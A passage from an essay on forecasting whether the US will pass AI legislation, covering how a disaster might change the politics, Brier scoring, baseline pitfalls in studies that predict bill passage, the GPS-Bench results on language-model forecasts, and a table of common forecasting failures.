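Wiblin expects a severe incident to change the kind of law Congress wants. Present bills try to improve safety while interfering with companies as little as possible. After a shock, he thinks, voters might want interference for its own sake, the legislators involved would know less about AI, and the demand would be reduced to a slogan such as "ban superintelligence". A disaster would therefore not necessarily revive the FRONTIER Act. An enforceable ban would be a very different law, but it would still resolve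 the worked question as "yes".

*Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, from Faster, Please!, a newsletter in favor of faster technological progress, lists reasons to doubt that governments will slow AI down: the failure to regulate social media, the economic benefits of AI, polarization in Washington, the Trump administration's limited ability to manage such an effort, and competition with China. Its writer has long doubted that governments would do so, but now thinks that fear of self-improving AI might lead them to.

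Most of these reasons apply more to Congress than to the executive branch, and the Commerce Department already restricted a frontier model in June 2026. The chance that some federal official restricts one before 2029 is therefore much higher than 25%. Anyone forecasting government control should estimate the chances of legislation and executive action separately.

### Checking the forecasts

The Brier score is the standard way to grade a probability forecast. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 25% forecast that a law will pass scores 0.06 if no law passes and 0.56 if one does. Over many questions, forecasters get better average scores if the events they give a 25% chance happen about a quarter of the time.

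A model's score is hard to judge without a baseline. In *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya*, Babafemi and Akinfaderin (2020) trained models on 460 Kenyan bills, of which 65 became law. Their best model had a Brier score of 0.15 and was right 81% of the time. Forecasting 14% for every bill, the share that passed, would have scored about 0.12, and always predicting failure would have been right about 86% of the time, so the model did worse on both measures. One likely reason is that the researchers balanced the training data by adding artificial examples of successful bills, which tends to make a model's probabilities of passage too high.

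The same problem affects studies of the US Congress. *Mathematical Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Utilizing Machine Learning Tools* (2025) cites a model that predicted whether bills would pass with 80.13% accuracy. Predicting that every AI bill would fail would have been right 97.5% of the time, though the 80.13% figure may come from a sample in which a larger share of bills passed.

#### GPS-Bench

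Le and colleagues published a benchmark in September 2026 that is the most direct test of whether language models can predict which AI measures will pass. It covers 1,233 AI laws, rules and bills from around the world. They graded predictions by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successful measures and the share of failed measures that the model predicted correctly. A model that always predicts failure scores only 0.50, even though most bills fail.

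| What the predictor had | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the country or state the measure came from | 0.86 |
| The measure's name and summary | 0.80 |
| The same, plus dated events that led up to it | 0.89 |
| Only the title, for 329 US bills | 0.51 to 0.55 |

The first row is high because US bills mostly failed and many foreign measures in the collection were already in force. A measure's origin was therefore more useful for prediction than its summary. Le and colleagues also found that the summaries still revealed the outcome for most US bills, even after they removed phrases such as "signed into law." When they gave the models only titles, the scores fell almost to chance. The title test used a different set of bills, so the leak may not explain the whole drop.

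Keeping past outcomes from a language model is hard. One of the models was supposed to have no training data from after September 2021, but it knew the answers to four of six questions about outcomes from 2023 or later. Failures are also slow to confirm, because a bill can still pass until its legislature adjourns. Le and colleagues found only three failed measures recent enough that the models would not already know the outcomes, and decided that three were too few for a fair test.

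They also report an earlier experiment in which a model forecast 48 real decisions on AI policy from 2023 to 2025. It was right 77% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.11, which is better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. However, the decisions were well known, and the model might have remembered some of them. On the harder cases it was right 66% of the time.

The title test doesn't rule out that AI can forecast legislation, because a title contains very little information and the models tested were years older than the best AI forecasters of late 2026. A better test will come after January 3, 2027, when the present Congress ends and Le and colleagues can score 68 predictions they have already made about pending measures.

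#### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The question drifts | The forecast rises when Congress passes a bill on AI research | Reread the exact question before each update |
| Unfinished cases are missing | Every past case in the sample ends with a law | Add the years of technologies that are still waiting |
| One cause counts twice | Several multipliers trace back to the same election or incident | Merge them into one |
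| The market covers something else | The price is high although the president opposes the bill | Read how the contract settles |
| There is no baseline | A study reports 80% accuracy and not the share of bills that failed | Score a forecaster who always gives the base rate |
| The answer leaks | Scores collapse when the model sees only titles | Test on bills that are still pending |
| The forecast ignores the clock | The number stays the same as the deadline approaches | Recalculate with the time left |

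The hazard formula can easily fix the last failure. A 25% chance over 25 months implies a rate of about 0.138 a year. If no law has passed by January 2028 and there is no other news, the chance for the remaining year should be about 13%.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, argues more broadly that people give probabilities more authority than they deserve. Most familiar probabilities come from a tested method, but some are only guesses. The paper criticizes estimates of human extinction and accepts that forecasting in general is useful. The chance of a law is easier to base on evidence, since past laws can be counted, but the multipliers in the judges' table are still guesses. A forecaster who shows the multipliers can at least explain the result to a policymaker who has to defend a decision based on it.

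One forecast with a deadline in 2029 can't show whether the method works. If no law passes, the skeptic's 7% will score better than the optimist's 60%, even if the optimist's reasoning was sound and a bill failed by one vote. It is better to forecast smaller, earlier events as well, such as whether a House committee will mark up a bill with binding duties by June 30, 2027, whether the House will pass one by the end of that year, and whether the Senate will hold a cloture vote on it. Those results will arrive in time to correct the multipliers.
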